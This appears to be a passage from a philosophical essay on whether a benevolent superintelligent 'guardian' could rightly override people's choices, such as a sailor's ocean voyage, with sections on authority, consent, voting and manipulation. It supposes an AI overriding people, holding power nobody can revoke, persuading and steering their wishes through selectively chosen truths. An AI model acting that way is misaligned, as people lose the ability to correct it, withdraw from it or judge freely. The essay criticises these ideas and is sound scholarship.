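Gheaus's argument supports the guardian less than Luck's use of it suggests. She lets parents keep some dominating power because children would lose intimacy and adequate care without it. The sailor can get intimacy from her friends, and the guardian could advise her about the weather even if it couldn't lock the harbour. The guardian also has the kind of monopoly that Gheaus wants to abolish, since nobody else could protect people from it. Gheaus notes that some domination for the sake of love is less objectionable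 for adults because, unlike children, they can leave most relationships.

Luck acknowledges that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not. He mentions an argument that people, like children, are too immature to govern themselves, but does not make it. Anyone making that argument has to explain what counts as maturity.

Adults don't count as children just because the guardian is wiser, since parents don't keep their authority for as long as they remain wiser than their children. A brilliant mother has no more right than an ordinary one to forbid her thirty-year-old daughter to sail. Children come of age when they can run their own lives reasonably well, even if their parents could run them better. The sailor met that standard years ago, and she still meets it if someone builds a more intelligent machine.

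A defender of the guardian could reply that running a life might become harder. A world full of superintelligent machines might offer drugs, contracts and virtual worlds that no human can assess, and an adult might be as helpless among them as a toddler near a busy road. This would justify some protection from those dangers, but it would not justify stopping the sailor, because the Southern Ocean would be no harder to understand than before.

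Parents also aim to make themselves unnecessary. They help a child cross the road partly so that one day she can cross it alone, and if they never let her learn, they have failed her even if they keep her safe. A guardian that expected to overrule people forever could not justify this by comparing itself to a good parent.

### Hinton's mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants developers to deliberately build something like a parent. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton told a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that developers should give AI "maternal instincts". Hinton expects any intelligent AI to try to stay alive and gain more control, so he thinks people cannot stay safe by dominating it. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent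 one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". He also expects most AI mothers to keep their maternal instincts, because they would not want people to die.

A baby affects what its mother does when its crying gets her out of bed at night. But crying works only because she cares, and she decides where the baby sleeps, what it eats and when it goes home. In Pettit's sense, the baby does not control her at all. Hinton proposes a way to make a superintelligence benevolent, which the guardian already is. He does not explain how the people it looks after could be free.

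TechCentral.ie collects several objections. The philosopher Paul Thagard points out that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. The article adds that a machine could at best simulate caring and might stop when its incentives changed. Others think "maternal instinct" is itself a cultural myth that poorly fits the varied reality of pregnancy and caregiving. Hinton made the proposal again at a New York summit in 2026, setting off a dispute with cognitive scientists, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026).

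These objections are to the concept of such a mother or to the idea that anyone could build one. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's objection would apply even if the plan worked. She called for AI that preserves "human dignity" and "human agency". A perfectly cared-for baby has very little agency, and a guardian that cares for people as a good mother would has to let them outgrow its care.

### Two accounts of authority

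Joseph Raz's account of authority is more favourable to the guardian than the comparison with parents. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argues that authorities exist to serve the people under them, a view he calls the service conception. Normally, an instruction binds someone if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following it than by deciding for herself. The instruction should be based on those reasons, and it replaces her own weighing of them.

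Suppose the sailor plans to leave on Tuesday and the guardian tells her to wait until Thursday because a storm is coming. She already has good reason to avoid storms, and the guardian is better at predicting them, so on Raz's view the instruction binds her. She should not add it to the barometer reading as further evidence, because the guardian has already taken that reading into account and she would be counting it twice.

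It is harder to say whether she must obey an instruction not to sail at all. She has a reason to stay alive, but she also has her own reasons for making the voyage. If the guardian could weigh all of these better than she can, Raz's test would seem to require her to stay at home. In a later article he added the condition that authority extends only to matters on which acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. The choice of departure date probably meets that condition, but the decision to cross an ocean probably does not, just as the decision to marry does not.

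This condition protects the sailor, but somebody has to judge which matters it covers, and the guardian may be better at that too. If so, Raz's test seems to give the guardian authority over the limits of its own authority, unless people should decide those limits for themselves.

Even if an instruction binds the sailor, the guardian does not automatically have a right to enforce it. She may be acting unreasonably if she leaves on Tuesday, but that does not entitle the guardian to lock the harbour. Raz distinguishes authority from justified force. For example, officials might be right to lock up someone with a dangerous infection without exercising any authority over him.

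In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that knowing better does not give someone a right to rule. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people know better than others which these are, but he calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know that her neighbour should stop smoking, but this gives her no right to walk into his house and take his cigarettes.

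Estlund thinks that power over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Human experts usually fail this test because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. The guardian would do better, because if people could check its forecasts and found them accurate for decades, nobody could reasonably deny that it knew more about storms. But the sailor could trust its figure of one in ten completely and still think the voyage worth the risk. She disagrees with the guardian about how to live, and her view is as reasonable as the view that a long life is better.

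Estlund allows that people sometimes come under authority they have not accepted. In his example, a flight attendant gives orders after a crash so that the passengers can help the injured. A passenger who refuses to accept her authority is still under it, because it would be wrong of him to refuse. Humanity would be in a similar position if the guardian ordered it to call off its war on the aliens. But the sailor wrongs nobody by refusing to stay at home, so this reasoning does not give the guardian authority over her.

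Raz and Estlund therefore disagree mainly about instructions like the one to wait until Thursday. Raz thinks the guardian's better judgement can make that instruction binding, while Estlund thinks it gives the sailor an excellent reason to listen but does not give the guardian authority. Neither account treats better judgement alone as enough to justify locking the harbour.

### When the guardian should step in

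A guardian also needs a rule for using its power. The table compares three rules in three cases: the sailor's voyage, the war on the aliens, and a woman who wants to spend the rest of her life in a simulated dream she will believe is real.

| Rule for overriding | The voyage | The dream | The war | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only to protect others | Allowed | Allowed | Stopped | The guardian finds harm to others in almost everything |
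| Never to prevent self-harm | Allowed | Allowed | The rule does not say | People ruin themselves while the guardian watches |
| Whenever it is best overall | Depends on the sums | Depends on the sums | Stopped | No choice is secure |

The rule about protecting others comes from John Stuart Mill. *On Liberty* (1859) argues that preventing harm to others is the only good reason for using power over adults against their will. Mill gave the example of a man about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him choose. The guardian has already warned the sailor, so under Mill's rule it may do no more.

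Mill did not extend this protection to children, or to societies he considered backward, for which he defended despotism. But he thought people were entitled to liberty once they could improve through discussion and persuasion. The sailor can do that, however much worse her judgement is than the guardian's, so a guardian could not use Mill's exceptions to justify overruling all of humanity.

Mill argued that when the public interferes in someone's private life, it will probably do so badly. That argument loses its force under the guardian, which probably would not interfere badly. His other argument, that a person's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", still applies.

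Mill's rule can be enforced more or less strictly. The Culture's slap-drone follows someone who has already committed a murder, so it doesn't prevent the first one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described a stricter system in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). His "Sysop" was a superintelligence that would run the physical world much as an operating system runs a computer, letting people do as they liked but stopping them from violating one another's rights. This would make murder impossible, but everything anyone did would depend on the machine's permission.

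Mill's rule is dangerous because almost everything people do affects someone else. Mill dealt with this by saying that a person's self-regarding faults become a matter for others when they violate a definite duty to a definite person. Human judges can rarely trace harm much further than that. But the guardian might foresee that the sailor's voyage will inspire her nephew to make the same trip, and that he will drown. If that counts as harm to others, the guardian could stop her without breaking the rule.

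In the University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence*, Huw Price and Karina Vold note that people easily ignore the suffering of strangers and even contribute to it. They think it would be dangerous to teach an AI that only some suffering matters, so its values would have to be better than ours. But an AI with better values might discourage lapses that people take for granted, such as favouring their own group. Price and Vold accept that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as with the freedom to keep slaves, make children work in factories or smoke in restaurants.

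An AI with good values would not necessarily impose them on everyone else. A vegetarian can think that eating meat is very wrong without forcing her neighbours to stop. She holds back partly because she knows that she might be wrong and that using force would start fights. A superintelligent guardian has much less reason to worry about either. If it holds back, it must be because it thinks people's choices deserve respect even when they are bad, and that respect would have to be strong to outweigh serious suffering.

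John C. Wright's *Golden Age* novels apply Mill's rule against overriding people for their own good much more strictly than Mill does in his bridge example. Wright's superintelligent machines, the Sophotechs, advise people but will not stop them from harming themselves. The hero's wife has retreated into a permanent dream, and the Sophotech that looks after her refuses to let him wake her. Another Sophotech argues that if machines could overrule people's ownership of their own lives, people would be only trustees of those lives and might take less care of them.

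This rule is ideal for the sailor. It is much worse for someone who makes an irreversible choice during a few terrible hours and would have been grateful the next morning to have been stopped. Mill's bridge example suggests an exception for people who do not understand what they are doing, and a defender of the rule could extend it to people in temporary despair. But every exception depends on the guardian's judgement of someone's state of mind, and a guardian that is allowed to treat recklessness as confusion could stop the sailor too.

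Luck's optimal freedom comes closest to the third rule, under which the guardian overrides people whenever that is best overall, counting their loss of freedom as a harm. He also mentions a narrower kind of paternalism, defended by John Kleinig, that allows interference only if it respects how people rank their own projects. This might let the guardian take cigarettes from a smoker who cares more about living to see her grandchildren, but it would not let the guardian stop a sailor who has put the voyage first.

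Without that restriction, the guardian decides by weighing the expected loss from the voyage against the expected benefit. Suppose the sailor can expect to live another forty years if she stays at home. A one-in-ten chance of drowning then shortens her life by about four years on average. If the guardian judges that the voyage is worth three years of ordinary life to her, and that deciding for herself is worth another two, the total is five and it lets her go. If it later decides that deciding for herself is worth only half a year, the total falls to three and a half and it locks the harbour, even though the sailor, the boat and the ocean haven't changed.

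## What valid consent to a guardian would require

The doctor has no right to take her neighbour's cigarettes unless he asks her to. The sailor's agreement might likewise give the guardian a right to stop her.

A person might agree to any of three things. The first is a single intervention, such as the guardian lifting her out of the water if her boat sinks. The second is a standing power for the guardian to override her whenever it thinks best. The third, if nobody has built the guardian yet, is its creation, which would affect everyone else as much as her. Her willingness to be rescued is not consent to a standing power, and even if she would accept that power over herself, she has no obvious right to accept it on behalf of her neighbours.

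### Five conditions

The most developed account of valid consent comes from medicine. A patient's agreement to an operation counts only if she is competent to decide, knows what matters about the operation and agrees voluntarily. Her agreement covers only that operation, and she can withdraw it. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, required that participants in an experiment be competent, informed and free to choose. It also allowed them to stop if they felt unable to go on.

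Competence is the easiest condition for the sailor to meet. Doctors consider a patient competent if she can understand a decision, weigh it up and settle on an answer, even if she knows less medicine than they do. But competence depends on the decision. Someone with early dementia may be able to refuse an injection but unable to sell a house. A standing power covers everything the sailor will ever do, which may be more than anyone can weigh up. But people marry and have children with very little idea of what will follow, and hardly anyone thinks their consent invalid.

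Information is harder to come by. A patient who doubts her surgeon can see another surgeon, but nearly everything the sailor learns about the guardian's plans comes from the guardian. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) objects to calling what a far more powerful system tells people "advice", because they cannot follow its reasons and, even if it explains them, cannot tell whether it would have explained a different decision just as convincingly. The guardian is honest and will not invent reasons, but it chooses which facts to mention, since most decisions involve more facts than anyone has time to hear. The sailor can check its storm forecasts against the storms, but if it predicts that at seventy she will be glad she granted it a standing power at thirty-five, she cannot check that until she is seventy.

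The guardian makes no threats, so the sailor's agreement might seem voluntary. But in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) worry about a "super-persuader", an AI that could argue almost anyone into almost any deal. If one existed, they argue, a person's agreement would no longer be nearly enough to make a deal acceptable. They suggest that her consent might count only if she had her own qualified AI adviser, or if a second AI assigned to protect her approved the deal. Such an adviser would also help with the information problem. But it would have to be roughly as capable as the guardian, or the guardian could outargue it too, and the sailor would have no better way to check the adviser than she has to check the guardian.

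Even if the guardian says nothing while a person decides whether to consent, it matters what happens if she refuses. If she refuses a particular rescue and the guardian respects that, her answer has made a difference. If she refuses to grant it a standing power to override her choices, it can still override her. Even if it promised never to do so, it would still have the power. Her agreement therefore doesn't give the guardian a right to that power, just as a prisoner who says he is happy in his cell doesn't give the prison governor the right to hold him, even if he means it.

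Consent usually covers only particular acts or circumstances. A patient who agrees to have her appendix removed has not agreed to lose her gallbladder, even if the surgeon notices a gallstone. A sailor can similarly ask to be rescued only if her boat has sunk and she has set off her beacon. "Do whatever is best for me" has no such limits. People do sign general powers of attorney that are almost as broad, but they can revoke them and take a dishonest attorney to court. Even a narrow instruction may allow more than the person expected when a guardian carries it out. If the sailor asks to be kept from drowning, a friend can only nag her about her life jacket, but a guardian could lock the harbour, which is the most reliable method.

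A guardian that nobody can defeat makes the other conditions for valid consent harder to meet, but it makes an assured power to withdraw consent impossible. Consent can be valid even if it can't be withdrawn for a while. A patient under anaesthetic can't call off her operation, but she wakes up a few hours later. The guardian's standing power has no such end. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that legislatures can safely delegate power to central banks and regulators because they can monitor these bodies and take the power back. A superintelligence would understand its supposed supervisors far better than they understood it. The guardian could adopt a rule of standing aside whenever someone withdraws consent, but people would have no way to make it follow that rule.

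Rost describes Evan Fox-Decent's theory that a state gets its authority from a duty to act for its people, much as a trustee does, whether or not they chose the state. This theory does not require consent, but as Rost presents it, the arrangement must still be revocable, a condition the guardian cannot meet.

### Slavery contracts and the mast

The sailor could try to give up the power to withdraw by making her consent irrevocable. Mill considered the extreme case in *On Liberty*, where he argued that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because the principle of freedom cannot require that a person "should be free not to be free". Mill wanted society to leave people's private choices alone out of respect for their liberty. But someone who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty, so respect for liberty is no reason to uphold the sale.

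The comparison with slavery is not exact. A slave's owner normally tells him what to do all day, while the sailor would still make thousands of choices after granting an irrevocable standing power. She would lose only the choice of whether to continue the arrangement, though she would then make every other choice only as long as the guardian allowed it. Someone who thinks freedom is the absence of interference may doubt that Mill's argument applies to her.

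Another of Mill's arguments fits the sailor better. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he accepted that people are usually the best judges of their own interests, but made an exception for someone who tries to decide irrevocably now what will be best for her in the distant future. He thought a person's judgement deserves trust when it rests on experience, especially present experience, and the sailor has not yet experienced the life she is agreeing to. He also thought the law should be very suspicious of perpetual contracts, and that if it enforced any, an impartial authority should be able to release people who had a good enough case. The sailor could ask for release too, but only the guardian could grant it, and it would be judging a case about its own power.

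People sometimes have good reason to bind themselves. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. He does beg, and they tighten the ropes. It would be odd to say they violated his freedom, because he gave the order with a clear head and begged under a spell. Some people with bipolar disorder make similar arrangements, now called Ulysses contracts, in which they ask doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. Being able to bind themselves gives these people more control over their lives.

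Ulysses knew which temptation was coming and chose the remedy himself, and his crew untied him once the ship had passed the Sirens. The sailor could make a similar contract with the guardian, for example by asking it to keep her ashore for a week after any bereavement. A permanent standing power is different because it puts her judgement today above all her later judgements. Suppose that at thirty-five she asks the guardian never to let her sail after sixty. At sixty she is fitter than she expected and has learned a great deal about boats. She wants to go, and nothing is impairing her judgement. If the guardian keeps her ashore, it enforces a decision she made when she knew less about being sixty than she does now.

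An agreement that lapses every year unless she renews it would avoid most of these problems. She could protect herself against a bad month without committing herself for life. She still wouldn't control the guardian, because the agreement would end only if the guardian let it. But Ulysses couldn't have untied himself either, and it seems reasonable to depend on trustworthy friends for an afternoon in order to hear the song. The case for binding oneself supports handing over particular decisions for limited periods, and it weakens as the periods get longer and the decisions more numerous.

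### Staying put as a way of agreeing

Hardly anyone signs a contract with their state, and most people under a guardian would not have signed one either. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that people consent tacitly to a government by enjoying any part of its territory, even if they only lodge there for a week or travel on its roads. By this reasoning, a sailor who used the guardian's weather forecast would have consented to its rule.

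It seems too quick to infer that a person has consented to a guardian because she benefits from its forecast, since she did not ask for the forecast. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who set up a public address system to entertain the street, each taking a day to run it. Nozick argued that a man who has enjoyed listening from his window does not have to give up a day when his turn comes. Someone who accepts a benefit may owe thanks for it, but she has not thereby agreed to the giver's terms. The inference is even weaker when people receive the benefit whether they want it or not.

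Locke also thought that anyone who had consented only tacitly could give up his property and leave, either to join another commonwealth or to found one in some empty part of the world. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day has no real choice of leaving. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea and drowning. In Hume's view, the man does not consent to that authority by staying aboard.

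People born under a guardian did not choose to live under it, and they may have no way to leave. If its power reaches everywhere, even people willing to risk death to leave could not get away from it, and it might well rescue them.

Many people living under a guardian would be content, a possibility that Hume's example of a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep leaves out. Locke gives a better example in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. A sleeping man is carried into a room and locked in. He wakes to find a friend he has longed to see and stays willingly, unaware that he could not leave. His willingness is real, but no one could infer it from his staying, because he would have had to stay even if he wanted to go. For the same reason, a guardian could not infer consent from the fact that people continue to live under it. If they had a real way out, staying would be some evidence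 of consent, and leaving would be a clear way to withdraw it.

### What a majority can agree to

A decision to create a guardian would have to be collective, and the obvious way to make it is by vote. Locke thought that a majority could bind the rest of a society, but only because each member had first agreed to join. Those who did not join "are left as they were". Nobody could opt out of a guardian in this way, because it would have power over everyone, including people who voted against it. If the objection to uncontrolled power is sound, those who voted for the guardian would have put the others under a master to satisfy their own preferences.

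Ordinary democracies also bind people who never agreed to join. Part of the justification is that the losers of a vote may win the next one, and courts protect some of their liberties in the meantime. After a vote to create a guardian, the losers might persuade everyone else and still be unable to reverse the result.

Requiring everyone to agree would be no better, since a single hermit could then veto a cure for a million sick children, whose parents never agreed to go without it. Anyone who appeals to consent has to take seriously that a society without a guardian imposes that absence on people who want one. The two impositions differ somewhat, because the parents have a strong claim to medicine but a much weaker claim to put their neighbours under a power that can't be removed. If the medicine were available only with such a power, the choice would be very hard, and no voting rule would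 make it fair to everybody.

Children could not vote on whether to accept a guardian, so adults would have to decide for them. Parents rightly agree to vaccinations for a child, but they are supposed to hand such decisions over as the child grows up. Locke denied that a father's promise could bind his son once the son was an adult. Parents who vote for a permanent guardian make a decision that their children can never make for themselves, even as adults.

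The same is true of people born later, and there would soon be many of them. Suppose everyone alive takes part in a referendum and 60 per cent vote for the guardian. Each year, a random 1.2 per cent of people die and the same number are born. After *t* years, the proportion of the living who took part is 0.988 to the power *t*.

| Years after the referendum | Share of the living who took part | Share who voted for the guardian |
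|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 15 | 83% | 50% |
| 58 | 50% | 30% |
| 100 | 30% | 18% |

The people who agreed to the guardian lose their majority after about 15 years, and after 58 years about half of those alive never voted. In a real population, voters would be replaced faster, because deaths are mostly among older people, who voted, rather than newborns, who did not. If everyone lived to about 83, which gives the same 1.2 per cent replacement rate, half of those alive would be non-voters after about 42 years, or after about 24 if nobody under 18 could vote.

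Thomas Jefferson made a similar calculation in a letter to James Madison in 1789. He used the mortality tables of the day to work out that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution should expire after that time. Madison replied that this would make government too unstable, and that later generations owe something for the improvements they inherit. His reply is a good defence of a constitution that people can amend, but it is less persuasive when they cannot amend it.

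A guardian might slow the turnover of voters by curing old age. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that superintelligence would soon free people from the limits of ageing. If only 0.1 per cent of people were replaced each year, the original voters would remain a majority for almost 700 years, but people born after the referendum would be outnumbered throughout that time by those who had settled the question without them.

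Repeating the vote every twenty years would let each generation have its say. The vote would be real only if the guardian gave up its power when it lost, and voters would have only the guardian's promise that it would. Jon Elster, who wrote an influential book about Ulysses and self-binding, later stressed that the comparison suits constitutions badly because the people who write them mostly bind others. A founding generation that creates a guardian would likewise bind the generations after it.

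### Asking the public first

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would remain until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable, and until there was "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Wozniak among the signatories. Ten years before the statement, Wozniak had said he looked forward to AI keeping humans as family pets. Rost counts more than 133,000 signatories.

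Public buy-in is weaker than consent, since a large majority could supply it over everyone else's objections. The statement also demands controllability, and a guardian that nobody can defeat would fail that condition even if every person on Earth wanted it. The signatories were presumably thinking of dangerous machines, not a perfectly benevolent one. Their condition still makes sense for the guardian, because people who cannot control it cannot withdraw their consent.

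When the statement came out, Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that nobody building these systems had been asking humanity whether it was all right. "We did – and they think it's unacceptable," he said, but the institute had asked only 2,000 adults in the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's people. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while only 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm's own report, gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

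Americans have stayed wary since. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 per cent of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61 per cent expected humans to keep little or no control of it. In a survey covered by Common Dreams in September 2026, 68 per cent of likely voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

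These answers show that developers lack public agreement now, at least in one country. They are less useful for judging how people would respond to an offer of the guardian, because the 64 per cent combines people who would never accept superhuman AI with people who would accept it once it was proven safe. For "expert-level" AI, the institute reported these groups separately: 17 per cent said never, and 40 per cent said not until it was safe and controllable. If opinion about superhuman AI divides similarly, many of the objectors might welcome a guardian whose goodness was certain, unless they also insisted on being able to control it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes closest to asking about withdrawing consent. In its survey of 1,007 likely voters, 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. They may have wanted it only in case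 the AI turned out to be dangerous, but it would work equally well for people who had changed their minds.

It is also unclear whether people want to make the decision themselves. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the course of advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first and national governments a close second. The two results are compatible if people mainly want someone other than the companies in charge. But leaving the decision to scientists is already a kind of delegation, and it would be strange to count a committee's agreement as humanity's consent.

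Most of humanity has had no chance to answer any of these questions. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If someone builds a superintelligence, she shares the risk whether or not she agrees. They conclude that fairness requires giving her a share of the benefits too. They also suggest that, in general, people who expose others to risk should compensate them for the risk itself, because it is impossible to compensate anyone who dies as a result.

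The guardian is assumed to pose no risk of destruction, but a person still comes under its power without having any say. A share of the benefits would leave her much better off but would not amount to her consent, just as a driver who dents a parked car and leaves generous payment under the wiper does not have the owner's permission. People owe compensation when they have gone ahead without asking, and sometimes it is the best they can do. It may also be hard to know what would compensate someone for having a master, particularly if she would not have sold her independence at any price.

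Aguirre wants to wait before building anything like a guardian, but he does not rule it out for ever. He writes that people may eventually choose to build systems that are less like tools and more like "wise and powerful benefactors". Because that decision would be irreversible, he thinks humanity as a whole should make it deliberately instead of letting companies and nations make it by racing one another. *The choice before us*, the closing chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, makes building such systems conditional on strong safety guarantees and "a meaningful global dialogue". Until then, he wants hard limits on computing power to keep AI at roughly human level. He thinks that even the best outcome of the alternative, with machines thinking and deciding for us, would make people "spoiled children".

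In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that if people wait, they can still build superintelligence later and almost everyone will get the rewards, but if they rush, they may lose everything. A guardian known to be good would not pose that danger, but the rest of the argument still applies, because a society without a guardian can create one later, while a society with one may be unable to go back to living without it. Aguirre admits that waiting will also delay cures, and that some people will die before they arrive.

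Waiting would not remove every obstacle to consent either. People who vote before the guardian exists are free of its influence but have no experience of living with it. They can get that experience only after it has been created, when it is too late to decide whether it should be. A long trial with weaker, removable systems might give people some relevant experience before they vote, and it is a better reason for delay than more opinion polls.

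### What people would agree to if they knew more

If real consent is difficult to get, the guardian might rely on hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under better conditions. Yudkowsky proposed the best-known version for a superintelligence in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004).

In this theory, a person's volition is what she really wants, which may differ from what she decides. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates this with two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and decides to ask for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. His volition is for box B, so someone who knows where the diamond is does not help him by handing him box A.

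Yudkowsky wanted an AI to extend this reasoning to all of humanity. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes a formula in which the AI would work out what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished to be and "had grown up farther together". In a later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, people would know everything the AI knows, consider every argument at its speed, and understand themselves perfectly. The AI would then act only where most existing people, improved in this way, would want the same thing, as nearly everyone would presumably want not to be turned into paperclips.

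This is attractive as a guide because the guardian would not be imposing its own tastes or have to treat today's prejudices as final. It would also have something to go on when it could not ask the people concerned, because they were unconscious or not yet born. Bostrom and colleagues make a more modest appeal to what people would choose. They suggest that most people would rather be certain of having power over one life, their own, than take a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of no power. Both options give power over one life on average, but only the first guarantees that people keep control of their own. A guardian that took this preference seriously would leave individuals a good deal of control over their lives, even if it never asked them.

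Yudkowsky's method is to work out what the sailor would want the AI to do if she knew everything the guardian knows. That better-informed woman might tell the AI to leave her less knowledgeable self alone, even if she saw no point in making the voyage herself because she already knew in detail how it would go. In the same way, a grown woman might be glad that nobody gave away the endings of the books she loved as a child.

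A person has not consented to a guardian just because she would agree to one. Ronald Dworkin, criticising another theory that relied on an imaginary agreement, wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value. If he learns on Tuesday that it is valuable, a buyer cannot make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Yudkowsky's proposal avoids this particular unfairness, because his imaginary people know more than the real ones. But a prediction of what better-informed people would agree to is still not an agreement. If an agent forges her client's signature on a contract while the client is in the next room, the client has a complaint even if the agent was certain, and right, that the client would have signed.

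Consent gives people the power to say no, even for bad reasons, and acting on a prediction of their answer instead of asking them takes that power away. Surgeons operate on an unconscious patient according to what he would probably want because they cannot wait for him to wake up, but once he is awake, they have to ask. Fred is awake, so the guardian can tell him that the diamond is in box B, and he will almost certainly change his mind. If he still asks for box A, a guardian that gives him box B has overridden him.

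The guardian would also have to work out itself what people would allow it to do, and nobody else could check the answer. Even an honest calculation would involve disputed choices. Some people think they would grow wiser by spending ten years in a monastery, others by spending ten years in a laboratory, and the two might lead to different wishes. Acting only where most people agree avoids some of these disputes, but it brings back the problem of the referendum, because a majority of imaginary people has no more right to bind a dissenter than a majority of real ones. Arbital's account also includes only people who exist now, so it again leaves out later generations.

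The guardian might find that people, if they knew more, would want it to get their actual consent before ruling them. Following their extrapolated volition would then mean asking them and accepting the answer of anyone who refused.

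## How a guardian changes the wishes and abilities of the people it looks after

Asking people what they want protects them less if the guardian has already shaped their answer. The guardian can foresee the sailor's voyage years ahead and could lead her to want something else. The harbour would stay open, the guardian would never override anyone, and people would truthfully say that they had always done as they liked.

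A benevolent guardian could end up shaping people's wishes without any scheme to control them. It would prefer not to block their choices, because that makes them unhappy, and a small change to someone's life at fourteen causes much less distress than a blocked choice at thirty-five. A guardian that is more reluctant to override people therefore has more reason to steer them.

### Four ways to keep a sailor at home

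The guardian informs the sailor when it tells her the odds of drowning, and persuades her when it argues that the voyage is not worth those odds. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. He writes that manipulation skips that process by deceiving them.

An honest guardian could still manipulate the sailor with the truth. Suppose it waits until the evening of her father's funeral to show her a letter from a drowned sailor's mother. The letter is true, but the guardian has chosen the time when she is least able to think about it. Manipulation therefore seems to include any influence that works by bypassing someone's judgement, even if nobody lies.

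The guardian could also steer her, leaving her judgement alone but setting the conditions in which her wishes form. The friend who climbs mountains is a real friend and the job inland is a good job, so she can judge each on its merits, but not the pattern they belong to, because she doesn't know it exists.

Even when the guardian only informs people, it has to choose which facts to mention, and unlike a human speaker, it knows what effect each one will have. If a woman plans to sail the Southern Ocean and the guardian knows that a particular fact will keep her ashore, mentioning that fact is nearly as effective as locking the harbour. The guardian treats her fairly if it picks facts because they matter to her decision, and would have told her the same things if they had made her more likely to go. But she hears only one conversation, so she can't check what it would have told her otherwise.

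Keeping quiet doesn't stop the guardian from influencing people either. Suppose a town needs a new school and the guardian has to choose between a site on the coast and one inland. It foresees that the coastal school will produce a dozen ocean sailors and the inland school none. A human council wouldn't know this, so nobody could accuse it of deciding how many sailors there should be, but the guardian will know whichever site it picks. It could ignore the sailors and decide on cost and flood risk alone, or it could tell the townspeople what it foresees and let them choose. Either would be better than building inland in order to have fewer sailors, even if the school ended up inland anyway.

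### Wanting only what one can get

People also adjust their wishes without anyone steering them. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster took the fable as his model for adaptive preferences, which are wishes people have because the alternatives are out of reach.

In a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did. The economist Amartya Sen thought the widows complained less because they had learned to expect so little, not because they were healthier.

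A guardian that reliably blocked ocean crossings would probably have a similar effect. People near the harbour would take up coastal sailing and tell one another that the open ocean is overrated. After two generations, they would still not be free to cross, but nobody would feel the loss. Nobody would try to leave, so the guardian would never have to stop anyone, and its record would look exactly like that of a guardian whose people had always been free to cross but preferred the coast.

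Adapting is often sensible. A runner who loses a leg may come to love swimming, and it would be cruel to tell her the love isn't really hers. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own endorsement distinguishes the good ones from the bad. The runner easily passes this test. A woman who gave up the ocean might pass it too, but she could still complain that the guardian chose the limit she adapted to and could lift it at any time.

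Lifting the limit would also show how deeply the guardian had changed people's wishes. If it opened the harbour and people began to want to cross again, their contentment had depended on the harbour being closed. But if it had steered them thoroughly enough, the wish would not return, and they would sincerely endorse the lives they had. The guardian would have shaped the people giving that endorsement, so it would be weak evidence that the guardian was right to shape them.

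### Which of her wishes should count

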